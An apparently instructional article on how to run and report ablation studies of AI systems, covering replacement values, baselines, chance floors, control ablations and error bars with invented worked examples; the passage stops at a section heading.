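# How to report a component ablation study: baselines, ranked effects, thresholds and error bars

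## What an ablation study is and what its report must show

An ablation study is an experiment that measures what each component of an AI system contributes. A researcher removes or disables one component, retests the system, and restores the component before moving on to the next. A component is any part that a researcher can remove separately, such as a term in the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), a layer of a neural network, an attention head (a unit that a language model uses to relate words to one another), a source of training data, or a module of an agent. If the score without a component is much lower than the score of the intact system, which has nothing removed, the system depended on that component.

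Researchers run ablation studies because most new systems combine several components. A paper might report that a new network architecture, a custom loss and a technique for enlarging the training data together beat an older system. The overall score doesn't show which component produced the gain. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for student researchers, points out that if 90% of the gain comes from a well-tuned standard method in the system, the new idea contributes little, and without an ablation nobody can tell.

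### From brain lesions to software

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means cutting tissue away. In *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* (English translation 1831), the French physician Flourens cut away a pigeon's cerebellum little by little. The bird lost the ability to fly, then to walk, then to stand, but could still see and hear. When he removed the cerebral lobes instead, the animal went blind and deaf but kept its balance. Flourens inferred from these losses that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the lobes house perception and will. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* credits him with pioneering the methodical use of lesions (deliberate damage to chosen regions) to find out which regions a behaviour needs. His rival Franz Joseph Gall, who trusted skull measurements more, had assigned the cerebellum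 to the reproductive drive, as *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts.

A committee that included the naturalist Georges Cuvier reviewed the experiments and accepted that the animals lost sight and hearing. It rejected Flourens's claim that the lobes were the only seat of sensation, because animals without them still reacted to a blow or a prick. Flourens replied with further experiments, including one on a hen that he watched for six months after removing both lobes. He wanted long survival because an animal fresh from surgery may fail because of the wound rather than the missing lobes. Both problems also arise in AI. An ablation supports a claim only about the ability that researchers measured, and any intervention does some general damage. Researchers can estimate that damage with a control ablation, a removal or disturbance of comparable size that should have no specific effect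 on that ability.

According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into computing. He used it in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had designed every module of those systems but couldn't tell from the design how much each one contributed to the whole. They could find out by removing a module and running the system again, as long as it still ran.

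In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) gave machine learning researchers similar advice, which was to run a system with and without a component and measure the difference. He called these comparisons "lesions". Langley also held that researchers who control both the algorithm and its environment generally don't need repeated observations or statistical tests. That claim doesn't suit neural networks, because training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so running the same recipe twice gives two different scores. In *ABLATOR* (2023), which presents software for running many ablations at once, Fostiropoulos and Itti start from the concern that a reported gain may be a statistical outlier rather than an effect of the new component.

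### Three kinds of ablation

The studies that now go by this name differ in when the removal happens, and the timing changes what a result means.

A researcher can ablate a component by retraining the system from scratch without it. Fostiropoulos and Itti did this across 2,337 models and 11 tabular datasets, switching residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer) on or off and varying other parts of the architecture, the training settings and the data preparation. In this kind of ablation, "the component matters" means that training without it produces a worse system, even though the remaining parts had all of training to compensate for its absence. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* reports that researchers often run ablations to justify a design choice after the fact, and retraining suits that purpose. It is also the natural test for a loss term or a data source,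 since neither leaves a separate part to switch off after training. Retraining requires at least one full training run per component.

The alternative is to leave the trained weights alone and switch a part off while the network runs. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) pointed out that machine learning ablations mostly changed a network's structure or implementation, whereas neuroscientists damage a brain that already works. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied the neuroscientists' approach to two very different computer vision networks to look for a brain-like organisation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the usual procedure as setting the output of a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer to zero during the forward pass (the computation that turns an input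 into an output) and measuring how far performance drops. Besides zero, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists averages, random noise and values from a different input as possible replacements.

When an ablation study of a trained network finds that a component matters, it means that this particular network relies on the component for the behaviour tested. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats it as close to a definition that removing a component important for an input should degrade performance on that input, and on similar inputs if the network's mechanisms generalise. The result doesn't show whether a network trained without the component would have managed without it. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous, because another component may have done the same job. Ablation also doesn't trace how components influence one another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses a related technique, patching,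 for that and reserves ablation for measuring causal importance.

Ablating an agent takes a third approach. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps, often with extra modules such as a memory, a search tool or a checker that reviews each answer. The researcher disables one module and runs the same tasks again without retraining anything. The model can still adapt during a task. Without the search tool, for example, it may answer from what it learned in training or find the information another way. "The component matters" then means that this model does the tasks worse with only its remaining modules. The same module might not help a stronger model. Newell's setting was fairly similar, since the speech systems of the 1970s were also programs assembled from separate modules.

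Different kinds of ablation can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose a layer performs a step that the other layers could easily have learned. The score may drop sharply when the layer is switched off in the finished network, but may hardly change when the network is trained without it. Both results would be correct, so calling the layer "important" means very little unless the report names the kind of ablation.

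### An invented example and its vocabulary

Suppose a system has five components, A to E, and answers 400 of 500 four-option questions correctly, a score of 80.0%. A researcher removes one component at a time, a design that Krishnamachari calls leave-one-out, and tests each reduced version on the same 500 questions.

| Component removed (invented data) | Right answers that turn wrong | Wrong answers that turn right | Total right | Score |
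|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 400 | 80.0% |
| A | 70 | 10 | 340 | 68.0% |
| B | 40 | 15 | 375 | 75.0% |
| C | 36 | 16 | 380 | 76.0% |
| D | 14 | 10 | 396 | 79.2% |
| E | 9 | 12 | 403 | 80.6% |

Removing a part can change the system's behaviour on many questions, and some of those changes turn wrong answers right, if only because a guess among four options is sometimes correct.

The baseline is the intact system's score under the same conditions as the ablated versions. In the invented study, it is 80.0%. A component's effect is the baseline minus the ablated score, in percentage points, so a positive effect means that removing the component lowered the score. The effects are 12.0 points for A, 5.0 for B, 4.0 for C, 0.8 for D and −0.6 for E. A test example is a single item on which the researcher scores the system, here one question worth 0.2 points.

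A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights; changing it gives a new run of the same setup. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results, such as runs with different seeds or scores on individual questions, spread around their average. The standard error measures how precisely the average estimates the true value. For *n* independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so halving it takes four times as many results. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the experiment. For the average of many results, it is roughly the average plus or minus two standard errors. Krishnamachari notes that beginners often confuse these quantities. They are easy to confuse on a chart because bars showing one standard error and bars showing a 95% interval differ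 only in length.

A paired comparison compares two versions' answers on each test example. The counts of changed answers in the invented data come from such a comparison and can't be recovered from the scores alone. The score after removing B would have been 75.0% whether the removal turned 25 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, or 40 and 15, or 125 and 100. The more answers change in both directions, the less certain the 5-point effect becomes.

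### What a bare table leaves out

Without the counts, the invented study shrinks to five scores:

| Version (invented data) | Score |
|---|---|
| Without A | 68.0% |
| Without B | 75.0% |
| Without C | 76.0% |
| Without D | 79.2% |
| Without E | 80.6% |

The 80.0% appears elsewhere in the imagined paper, among the main results. A reader can see that the version without A scored lowest, but can conclude little more. Even "without" is unclear, since it could describe a retrained system, a trained network with a part set to zero, or an agent with a module disabled. Krishnamachari makes a similar complaint about a bare claim that one job-scheduling method improves on another by 60%. The improvement could be genuine, the result of one lucky seed, or an artefact of an unrealistic workload, and the reader cannot tell which.

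The baseline is the score that each ablated score is compared with. The table alone doesn't show whether the 80.0% baseline came from the same 500 questions, prompt and code version as the five ablated scores. If it came from an earlier run with a more carefully tuned setup, part of every effect is due to the difference in setup. The table also omits the floor, the score obtainable without the ability under test, which is 25% for guessing among four options.

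Ranked effects show which components matter most. The reader of the bare table has to do five subtractions to rank them, and then finds B and C one point apart. On 500 questions, one point is five answers. The table does not give the number of questions, so the reader cannot work out how many answers separate B and C or judge whether B really outranks C.

The reader needs a critical threshold, the stated effect size above which a component counts as critical. Without one, the researchers in the invented study could look at the scores and then call only A critical, or A, B and C, depending on which suited their argument. A verbal criterion leaves the same problem. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* counts a neuron as causally important if removing it "significantly harms performance", which leaves each researcher to decide how much harm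 is enough.

The report also needs a rule for the components at the bottom of the table. Langley advised that a component that does not aid learning can be safely omitted, which suggests omitting E and perhaps D. But failing to detect an effect does not show that the effect is small. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within a margin that the researchers set before seeing the data.

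Error bars show how much a result might vary if the study were repeated, with either new questions or a new seed. Five hundred answers from one trained model are evidence about how that model would do on similar questions, but not about how a second training run would score. Krishnamachari gives the parallel of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run of a network and reports a million observations, when the student has observed one experiment a million times. In a retraining study, then, a table from a single seed cannot separate a component's effect from the luck of the run. The training seed matters less when a part is switched off in a fixed network, so long as the authors confine their claim to that network. Of the invented rows, E is the most likely to mislead for this reason. Removing E raised the score by a net three questions, and the table doesn't show whether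 a second attempt would turn that gain into a loss.

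## Describing what was removed and what replaced it

The size of a component's effect depends partly on how the researcher removed it. If the network is already trained, the later layers still take the component's output as input, so the researcher has to supply a replacement value. If the system is retrained without the component, no replacement is needed, but the researcher has to decide how large the reduced version is and how long it trains. An agent that loses its search tool may receive an error message, an empty list of results, or instructions that never mention search. Readers therefore can't interpret the 5.0-point effect of component B in the invented study without knowing what "without B" involved.

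### Replacement values in a trained network

Let *c*(*x*) be the output, or activation, that a component produces for input *x*. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several ways of overwriting it while the rest of the network runs as usual:

- Zero ablation replaces *c*(*x*) with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces *c*(*x*) with *m* = [*c*(*x*₁) + *c*(*x*₂) + … + *c*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*, the component's average output over a reference set of *n* inputs.
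- Resample ablation replaces *c*(*x*) with *c*(*x*′), the component's output for another input *x*′ drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, replaces *c*(*x*) with the constant *k* that gives the ablated network the lowest average loss on the task.

Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, including any part that is the same for every input. Mean and resample ablation keep that constant part and remove only what varies across the reference set. For example, if every text in the set is an English sentence about two people, the average output can still encode that the text is English and that a name comes next.

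Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of replacement can reverse an ablation's result. They studied a tiny network whose weights came from a compiler rather than from training, so they knew exactly how it worked. It calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", and it uses one of its connections only for each character's position. Because positions are the same in every text, resample ablation leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys them and the connection looks essential. Three automatic methods for finding important connections had seemed to fail on such networks because they used resample ablation and the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching key, and with all three methods testing individual connections, each recovered the correct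 connections perfectly.

The replacements also differ in how far they push the network from its usual states. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero is not a special value for the network. If a component normally outputs values near 10, the later layers may never have received a 0. A mean is usually closer to the normal range, although the average of two very different outputs may be a value the component never produces.

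Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer replacement values from a second, deliberately chosen prompt, which tend to disturb the network less and allow a more precise test. A researcher studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" can insert activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the components that handle the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find those that handle the language. The second prompt determines which information the ablation removes, so an ablation report needs to include the prompt or the rule that generated it.

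A replacement value that looks normal can still distort the result if it belongs to the wrong input. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. If the researcher inserts the component's output for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with full confidence. Both cases remove the component's information about the current input, but the second result looks far worse.

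Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't have a lower average loss than the best constant in it. So no such replacement can do less damage than *k*, as measured by the loss that *k* minimizes. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, and that the fitted constant may activate mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task. Researchers also have to fit *k* to data, and if those data include the test questions, the measured effect will be too small.

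### A case where zero and mean ablation disagree

Suppose a small network adds a number from the component under test to a number from the rest of the network, and answers "yes" when the sum exceeds 10. Over four questions, the component outputs 9, 11, 9 and 11, for an average of 10.

| Correct answer (invented data) | Component's output | Rest of network | Intact sum | Sum under zero ablation | Sum under mean ablation |
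|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Yes | 11 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 12 |
| No | 9 | −2 | 7 | −2 | 8 |
| No | 11 | −3 | 8 | −3 | 7 |

The intact network gets all four questions right. Under zero ablation every sum falls below 10, so the network always answers "no" and its score drops to 50%. Under mean ablation it still gets all four right. The component's effect is 50 points by one method and 0 by the other, and both figures are correct, because the network depends on the component's steady output of about 10 but not on its variation from question to question.

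The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. If the researcher had averaged over other texts and got a mean output of 6 for the component, the four sums would be 9, 8, 4 and 3. The network would again output "no" every time, and mean ablation would also give an effect of 50 points.

Published studies use the word "mean" for different calculations. Li and Janson averaged each component's output over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position (a token is a word or piece of a word). They had to adjust the averages near the end of the longest prompts because so few prompts reached those positions that an average could be the output for a single prompt and reveal which prompt it was. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) averaged weights rather than activations. It found that replacing damaged weights with the mean of the whole weight matrix gave results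 close to zero ablation, while row and column means changed the generated text more.

### How much the choice changes published results

Li and Janson tested every attention head and MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They measured damage as the distance between the ablated network's predictions and the intact network's. Their reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output for a matching sentence with different names. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranks the components by importance in the same order as counterfactual ablation.

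| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average damage per component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation did and 33.0% of the damage that mean ablation did. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from zero and mean ablation to spoofing. Counterfactual ablation is another ablation method, not a ground truth, so the correlations are better evidence that the methods disagree than that any one of them is right.

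Miller and colleagues found similar instability in scores for circuits. A circuit is a set of network components that researchers believe carries out a particular task. To test one, they often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The best-known circuit, for the same name-completion task in GPT-2, originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value and ablated either whole components or the connections between them, at either selected token positions or all of them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The score also rose steadily with the size of the reference set, which held about seven examples per sentence template in the original study. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

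GPT-2 may be an unusually difficult case. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured the correlation between the accuracy lost under zero ablation and under mean ablation in several model families. It was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the mean activation was almost exactly zero, so the two methods replaced activations with nearly the same value. GPT-2's means were often clearly nonzero. But the study averaged over all units in all layers, so individual components in the newer models may still have means far from zero.

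Several 2026 studies repeated their main ablations with a second replacement value. The main findings usually held, but the effect sizes changed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the same five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with each method. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's MLP block was the most important part of GPT-2 small for recalling facts under zero, mean and swapped activations, but the size of the measured contrasts depended on the method. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that circuit scores varied more under zero ablation, which it describes as the harsher intervention.

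Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models of up to about 4 billion parameters and ablated them first with zeros, then with means. For circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits built from single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuits.

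Their conclusions held whether they replaced the removed components with zeros or means. Under one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks hurt that task barely more than removing another task's circuit, by 0.7 points with zeros and 1.6 with means. For neuron circuits, the gap was 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with means. The two replacements agreed least for some neuron circuits in two Llama models. Removing those circuits did more damage than removing random sets of the same size, but the difference, as a share of the intact score, fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zeros to 0.39 and 0.36 with means.

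A second replacement value is most useful when an ablation breaks the system. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed groups of roughly five to ten attention heads in two reasoning models. Zeroing one group, which they had identified from trivia questions, reduced the smaller model's score to 0.00 on all four benchmarks. One benchmark was GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which random guesses would earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Those heads may be necessary for every task, or the zeros may have disrupted the layers that follow. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

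On this evidence, authors should state the replacement value, repeat at least the ablations with the largest effects using a different value, and avoid comparing effect sizes with those from papers that used another method.

### Where in the text the ablation happens

A language model's components produce an output at every token, so readers can't tell from "we ablated the head" which positions the researcher changed. For example, Li and Janson did not change the first position when they used zero ablation. That position holds the same padding token in every text, and attention heads may read from it when nothing else in the text stands out.

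The choice of token also matters when researchers measure the effect at only one. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines this for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, out of thousands. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its contribution at one token and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. A feature may be active at a hundred tokens, and by convention researchers measure at the one where it is most active. But each autoencoder assigns its own activations, so the same feature can be most active at different tokens in two autoencoders. Comparing the two effects then mixes the difference between the features with the difference between the tokens.

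Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, any two of them had the same peak token for only 13.9% of features, against 3.5% by chance. When Noël measured each autoencoder at its own peak tokens, 7.6% of the variance in effects came from features that seemed to behave differently in different autoencoders. That share fell to 0.0% when all six were measured at the same tokens. In Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under another rule for choosing the shared tokens, so the size of the correction is less certain there.

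Agreement on the peak token fell as Noël enlarged the test set, because more text offers more candidate positions. The problem also appears in autoencoders that Google has released, where none of 15 pairs agreed on the token for more than 48% of matched features.

Noël then checked how five well-known papers described their single-feature ablations. In the sections Noël reviewed, four didn't state the position, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. Some of these studies may have controlled the position without reporting it. Noël's own earlier draft also left it out. That draft concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but Noël withdrew the claim after measuring at shared positions.

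The report should also give the size of the intervention, because subtracting a strongly active feature disturbs the network more than subtracting a weak one. Noël compared a trained autoencoder's rarest features with similar features from a random one and found that the trained features had 0.68 times the effect. Dividing each effect by the size of the disturbance raised the ratio to 1.69, so the trained features had the larger effect per unit of disturbance.

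### Retraining without the component

A retrained version needs no replacement value, but its score depends on its training settings. Suppose the researcher in the invented study tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) for the intact system, then trained the version without B at the same rate. The 5.0-point effect would include any loss caused by a learning rate that doesn't suit the reduced version. If fresh tuning raised that version's score from 75.0% to 78.0%, B's effect would shrink to 2.0 points and B would rank below C, whose effect is 4.0 points. Retuning only the version without B would also be unfair, so every version should get the same number of tuning trials, using data outside the test set.

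Keeping the old settings is still defensible when a full search would take too much compute. The result then measures how this recipe performs with B deleted, which may differ from how the best system without B could perform.

Removing a layer also makes the network smaller, and a smaller network may score lower whatever the layer did. For example, a hypothetical network with six layers of 512 × 512 weights has 1,572,864 parameters, and removing one layer leaves 1,310,720. Widening the remaining five layers from 512 to 561 units brings the total back to about 1.57 million. Removing the layer without widening the others tests the layer together with its parameters. Widening the others tests whether those parameters are more useful in a separate layer than spread across the rest. Authors can choose either test, but they should give both parameter counts.

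"The same training budget" is also ambiguous. If a data source supplies 20 million of 100 million training examples, a single pass without it has 80 million examples. Stopping there confounds the loss of the source with shorter training, while continuing to 100 million means showing the model some of the remaining examples twice. A smaller network also trains faster, so the same number of steps is not the same amount of computation. The methods section should name the quantity the researcher held fixed and the stopping rule.

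### Disabling a module of an agent

A researcher ablating an agent can delete a module or replace it with something simpler. Deleting a search tool tests whether the agent benefits from search at all, while replacing it with a basic keyword search tests whether the more elaborate tool is worth having. An agent could lose 20 points in the first test and 1 point in the second, and a table row labeled "without search" could describe either.

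If a search tool is deleted but the instructions still describe it, the model may keep calling it, receive error messages and run out of steps. Part of the measured effect would then come from the errors, much as a misleading activation adds damage in a trained network. Removing the tool from the instructions avoids this but changes the prompt, so the paper should report the exact wording of both versions. If the tool instead returns "no results", the model may take the reply as evidence that the information doesn't exist.

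Removing other modules also leaves it unclear what replaced them. Without a checker, the agent might submit its first answer, or it might review its own work in the main prompt. Without a long-term memory, it might see nothing from earlier steps, or it might see the last few messages in full. Disabling a module also frees up model calls and text length. An agent that can use these for further attempts may recover some of the lost score, so the report needs to state the limits on steps, calls and text for each version.

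### What the methods paragraph must state

Every methods paragraph should name the component, the kind of ablation and anything else that changed when the component did. The other details to report depend on the kind of study.

- For a trained network, authors should state which output or weights they overwrote and with what value. They should describe the source and size of any reference set and explain how they averaged over it. They also need to give the token positions that they ablated and measured, and any scaling of the effect.
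- For a retraining study, they should state which settings they tuned afresh and with how many trials, the parameter count of each version, and the training budget in examples, steps or computation.
- For an agent, they should state whether they deleted the module or replaced it, what the model received when it tried to use the module, how the instructions changed, and what limits applied to each version.

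If B in the invented study were an attention head in a trained network, the paragraph could be as short as this:

> We replaced the output of attention head B with its mean at each token position, calculated over 2,000 training questions that do not appear in the test set. We ablated every position except the first, which holds the same marker in every text, and scored the model's choice among the four options at the final token. We changed no weights and used the same prompt and 500 questions as for the intact system. We then repeated the ablation using zeros instead of the means, and we report both effects.

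## Reporting the baseline and control ablations

An error in the baseline shifts every effect in an ablation table. In the invented study, the baseline is 400 right answers out of 500, or 80%. The standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* questions is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], here √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. About two standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. The score, the number of questions and the interval belong in the top row of the ablation table, next to the 25% floor.

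The interval from 76.5% to 83.5% describes only the intact system. Because all six versions answered the same questions, a reader can't judge an effect by checking whether the ablated score falls outside that interval.

### Three ways to express one loss

Component A's effect of 12.0 points is also 12/80, or 15%, of the baseline, and 12/55, or 22%, of the distance between the baseline and the floor. The same 12 points can mean very different things in systems with other baselines:

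| Baseline and ablated score (invented data) | Loss in points | Share of baseline | Share of distance to the 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 68% | 12 | 15% | 22% |
| 37% to 25% | 12 | 32% | 100% |
| 99% to 87% | 12 | 12% | 16% |

Points are the easiest figure to check, since a drop of 12.0 points is a net loss of 60 answers out of 500. But they mislead readers who compare systems with different baselines. The system in the second row lost all of its accuracy above chance, while the one in the third row lost about a sixth.

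Expressing a drop as a share of the baseline score counts lucky guesses as ability. A system that falls from 80% to the 25% expected from guessing has lost only 69% of its score. The figure also depends on whether authors count right or wrong answers, so they can pick whichever sounds better. Removing A cuts right answers by 15%, from 400 to 340, and raises wrong answers by 60%, from 100 to 160.

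The share of the distance to the floor avoids both problems, but only if the floor is correct. If option C is the right answer to 30% of the questions, a system that always picks C scores 30%, and A's share rises to 12/50, or 24%. If a model can score 40% from the wording of the options alone, the floor is 40% and A's share is 30%. Authors can measure this floor by running the model without the questions. The share can also exceed 100%, because a system that stops giving valid answers scores below the floor. This probably happened to the reasoning model that scored 0.00 on GPQA.

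All these measures work badly when the baseline is close to the floor. If the baseline is 30% on 500 questions and the floor is 25%, no removal can lower accuracy by much more than 5 points, however important the component is. The baseline's 95% interval runs from about 26% to 34%, so its true distance from the floor could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. A 3-point effect might then be a third of that distance or three times it. A different formula would not fix this, but an easier test or many more questions would help.

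A low baseline is less of a problem when chance accuracy is even lower. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested whether language models could complete a repeated pair of random tokens. OLMo 1B, a small open model, did so in 20 of 2,000 sequences (1.00%), but in only one after Xu removed three attention heads. The loss is 0.95 percentage points, or 95% of the baseline. A random guess would be right about once in 9,900 tries, so the relative loss is more informative here, but it is based on a difference of only 19 sequences.

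When baseline accuracy is close to 100%, the questions may be too easy to show the damage from an ablation. Removing a component could make the system less certain of every answer without changing any of them, so a harder test is needed. Reporting error counts also helps, because a fall from 99% to 97% is 2 points but triples the number of wrong answers.

Krishnamachari recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect where it helps, then the confidence interval and the conditions, with any significance test last. For A, the entry would begin "12.0 points (80.0% to 68.0%), 22% of the distance to the 25% floor".

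### Rerunning the intact system

Suppose the 80.0% in the invented study came from the main experiment, which used a better prompt, and the intact system scores 78.0% with the prompt used for the ablations. Every effect is then 2.0 points too large. The corrected effects are 10.0 for A, 3.0 for B, 2.0 for C, −1.2 for D and −2.6 for E. The order stays the same because all five fall by the same amount, but C loses half its effect and D goes from slightly useful to slightly harmful.

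Real differences in test conditions can be much larger. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes a model for linked database tables that researchers had evaluated under two sets of rules. The looser rules let the model use the labels of earlier test cases. Under the benchmark's own rules, its ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, was more than ten points lower on two classification tasks. Researchers in that field still often copy scores from one another's papers, and the paper acknowledges that its own team has done so too.

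The practice is also common elsewhere. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the competing models under one setup. In graph learning, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of papers listed at least one result that was significantly worse than one an earlier paper had recorded with the same method.

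*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two more cases. Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving models' reasoning and found that the papers significantly underreported the models' scores before that training. McGreivy and Hakim found the same fault in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than conventional methods.

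These cases concern the scores of competing methods or earlier models, where a low reference score makes the new work look better. In an ablation study, researchers may instead be tempted to report a high baseline, because taking it from the best-tuned run makes every component look more important.

Re-measuring the baseline takes little work when nothing needs retraining, because authors only have to evaluate the intact system again. In a retraining study, they need to retrain it with the same seeds and tuning effort as the reduced versions. If the new score differs from the headline score, they should report both and explain the difference.

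The order of the runs matters as well. If researchers test the intact system in March and the ablated versions in May, any change in hardware or software between those dates affects only the ablated versions. Krishnamachari advises shuffling the order and running both versions within each block of shared conditions. This is especially useful for agents, since a provider may update the underlying model or a website may change between runs. Alternating the intact and ablated agents task by task spreads such changes over both.

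Running the intact system twice with the same seeds also helps, because any difference between the two runs comes from the test procedure. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, did this with its unmodified base system and treated the rerun as a placebo.

In a trained network, authors can make a similar check by running the ablation code with edits that should have no effect. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) did this in four ways, including adding zero to an activation and overwriting it with its own saved value. These runs can catch code that accidentally alters the network, for example by rounding activations when it writes them back.

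### What a control ablation adds

A control ablation shows how much the score changes after comparable damage elsewhere or in another form, which an unchanged rerun can't show because nothing is ablated. If removing any three attention heads from a layer lowers the score by about 10 points, a 12-point drop from removing three particular heads is weak evidence that those heads are special.

"Comparable" can refer to several properties, and the paper has to name the ones it matched:

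- **Number.** *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) compared the removal of chosen layers with the removal of equally many random layers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the random removals did more damage on average, though the six-layer controls varied so much that the study urges caution.
- **Location.** Xu drew random heads from the same layers as the heads under test, with the same number in each layer. As an upper bound, Xu also removed every head in those layers.
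- **Magnitude.** *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added random features to its control until their total contribution to the activations was about as large as that of the features under test.
- **Disruption.** *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which added directions to a model's activations rather than removing anything, used random directions that changed the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

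Ablations that retrain a model or test an agent also need controls. If an ablation removes a data source that supplies 20 million training examples, the control removes 20 million examples at random from the whole training set. One step in the robot study selected 87 of 175 items, and the control replaced it with random draws of 87, which separated the value of the selection from that of having fewer items. For an agent's search tool, a control might return passages of the usual length on unrelated subjects.

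### Size-matched controls in image classifiers

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, matched their control to the ablation in both location and magnitude. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that mix two kinds of block. Attention blocks compare patches of the image with one another, while Mamba blocks scan the patches in sequence and keep a running summary. Kousar and Zia wanted to know how much of the accuracy drop after removing a block comes from losing the block's computation, and how much would follow from any disturbance of the same size at the same place.

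They tested three sizes of MambaVision on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They also tested two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that their method could detect a specific effect where one existed. Their measured baselines matched the published values.

For each block, they compared three interventions:

1. **Mean ablation.** They replaced the block's output *x* with its average *x̄* over 256 images, calculated separately for each channel (each number in the output vector). This is the same as adding the disturbance Δ = *x̄* − *x* to the output.
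2. **Shuffled control.** They left the output in place and added Δ with its channels in a random order, using the same order for every image and position. They repeated this with ten random orders and averaged the results.
3. **Sign-flip control.** They added Δ with every value in its own channel, but reversed the signs of about half the values at random. They used three such draws.

For example, if Δ were (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version could be (0, 2, 3, −1) and a sign-flipped version (3, 1, 0, −2). All three have the same length, √14, and enter the network at the same point, but only the original lines up with what the block computed. Shuffling can put a large value into a channel that normally carries small ones, which may do extra harm. Sign-flipping avoids this but leaves about half the channels the same as in the real ablation, so Kousar and Zia use it as a secondary check.

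The content effect of block *b* is the difference in accuracy between the control and the real ablation:

*C*_b = 100 × average over images of (*control*ᵢ − *ablated*ᵢ)

Here *ablated*ᵢ is 1 if the network classifies image *i* correctly after the real ablation and 0 otherwise. *control*ᵢ is the share of control draws under which the network classifies that image correctly. The result is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the control, in points. A positive value means the real ablation does more damage than its size and location explain.

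#### The block that looked most important

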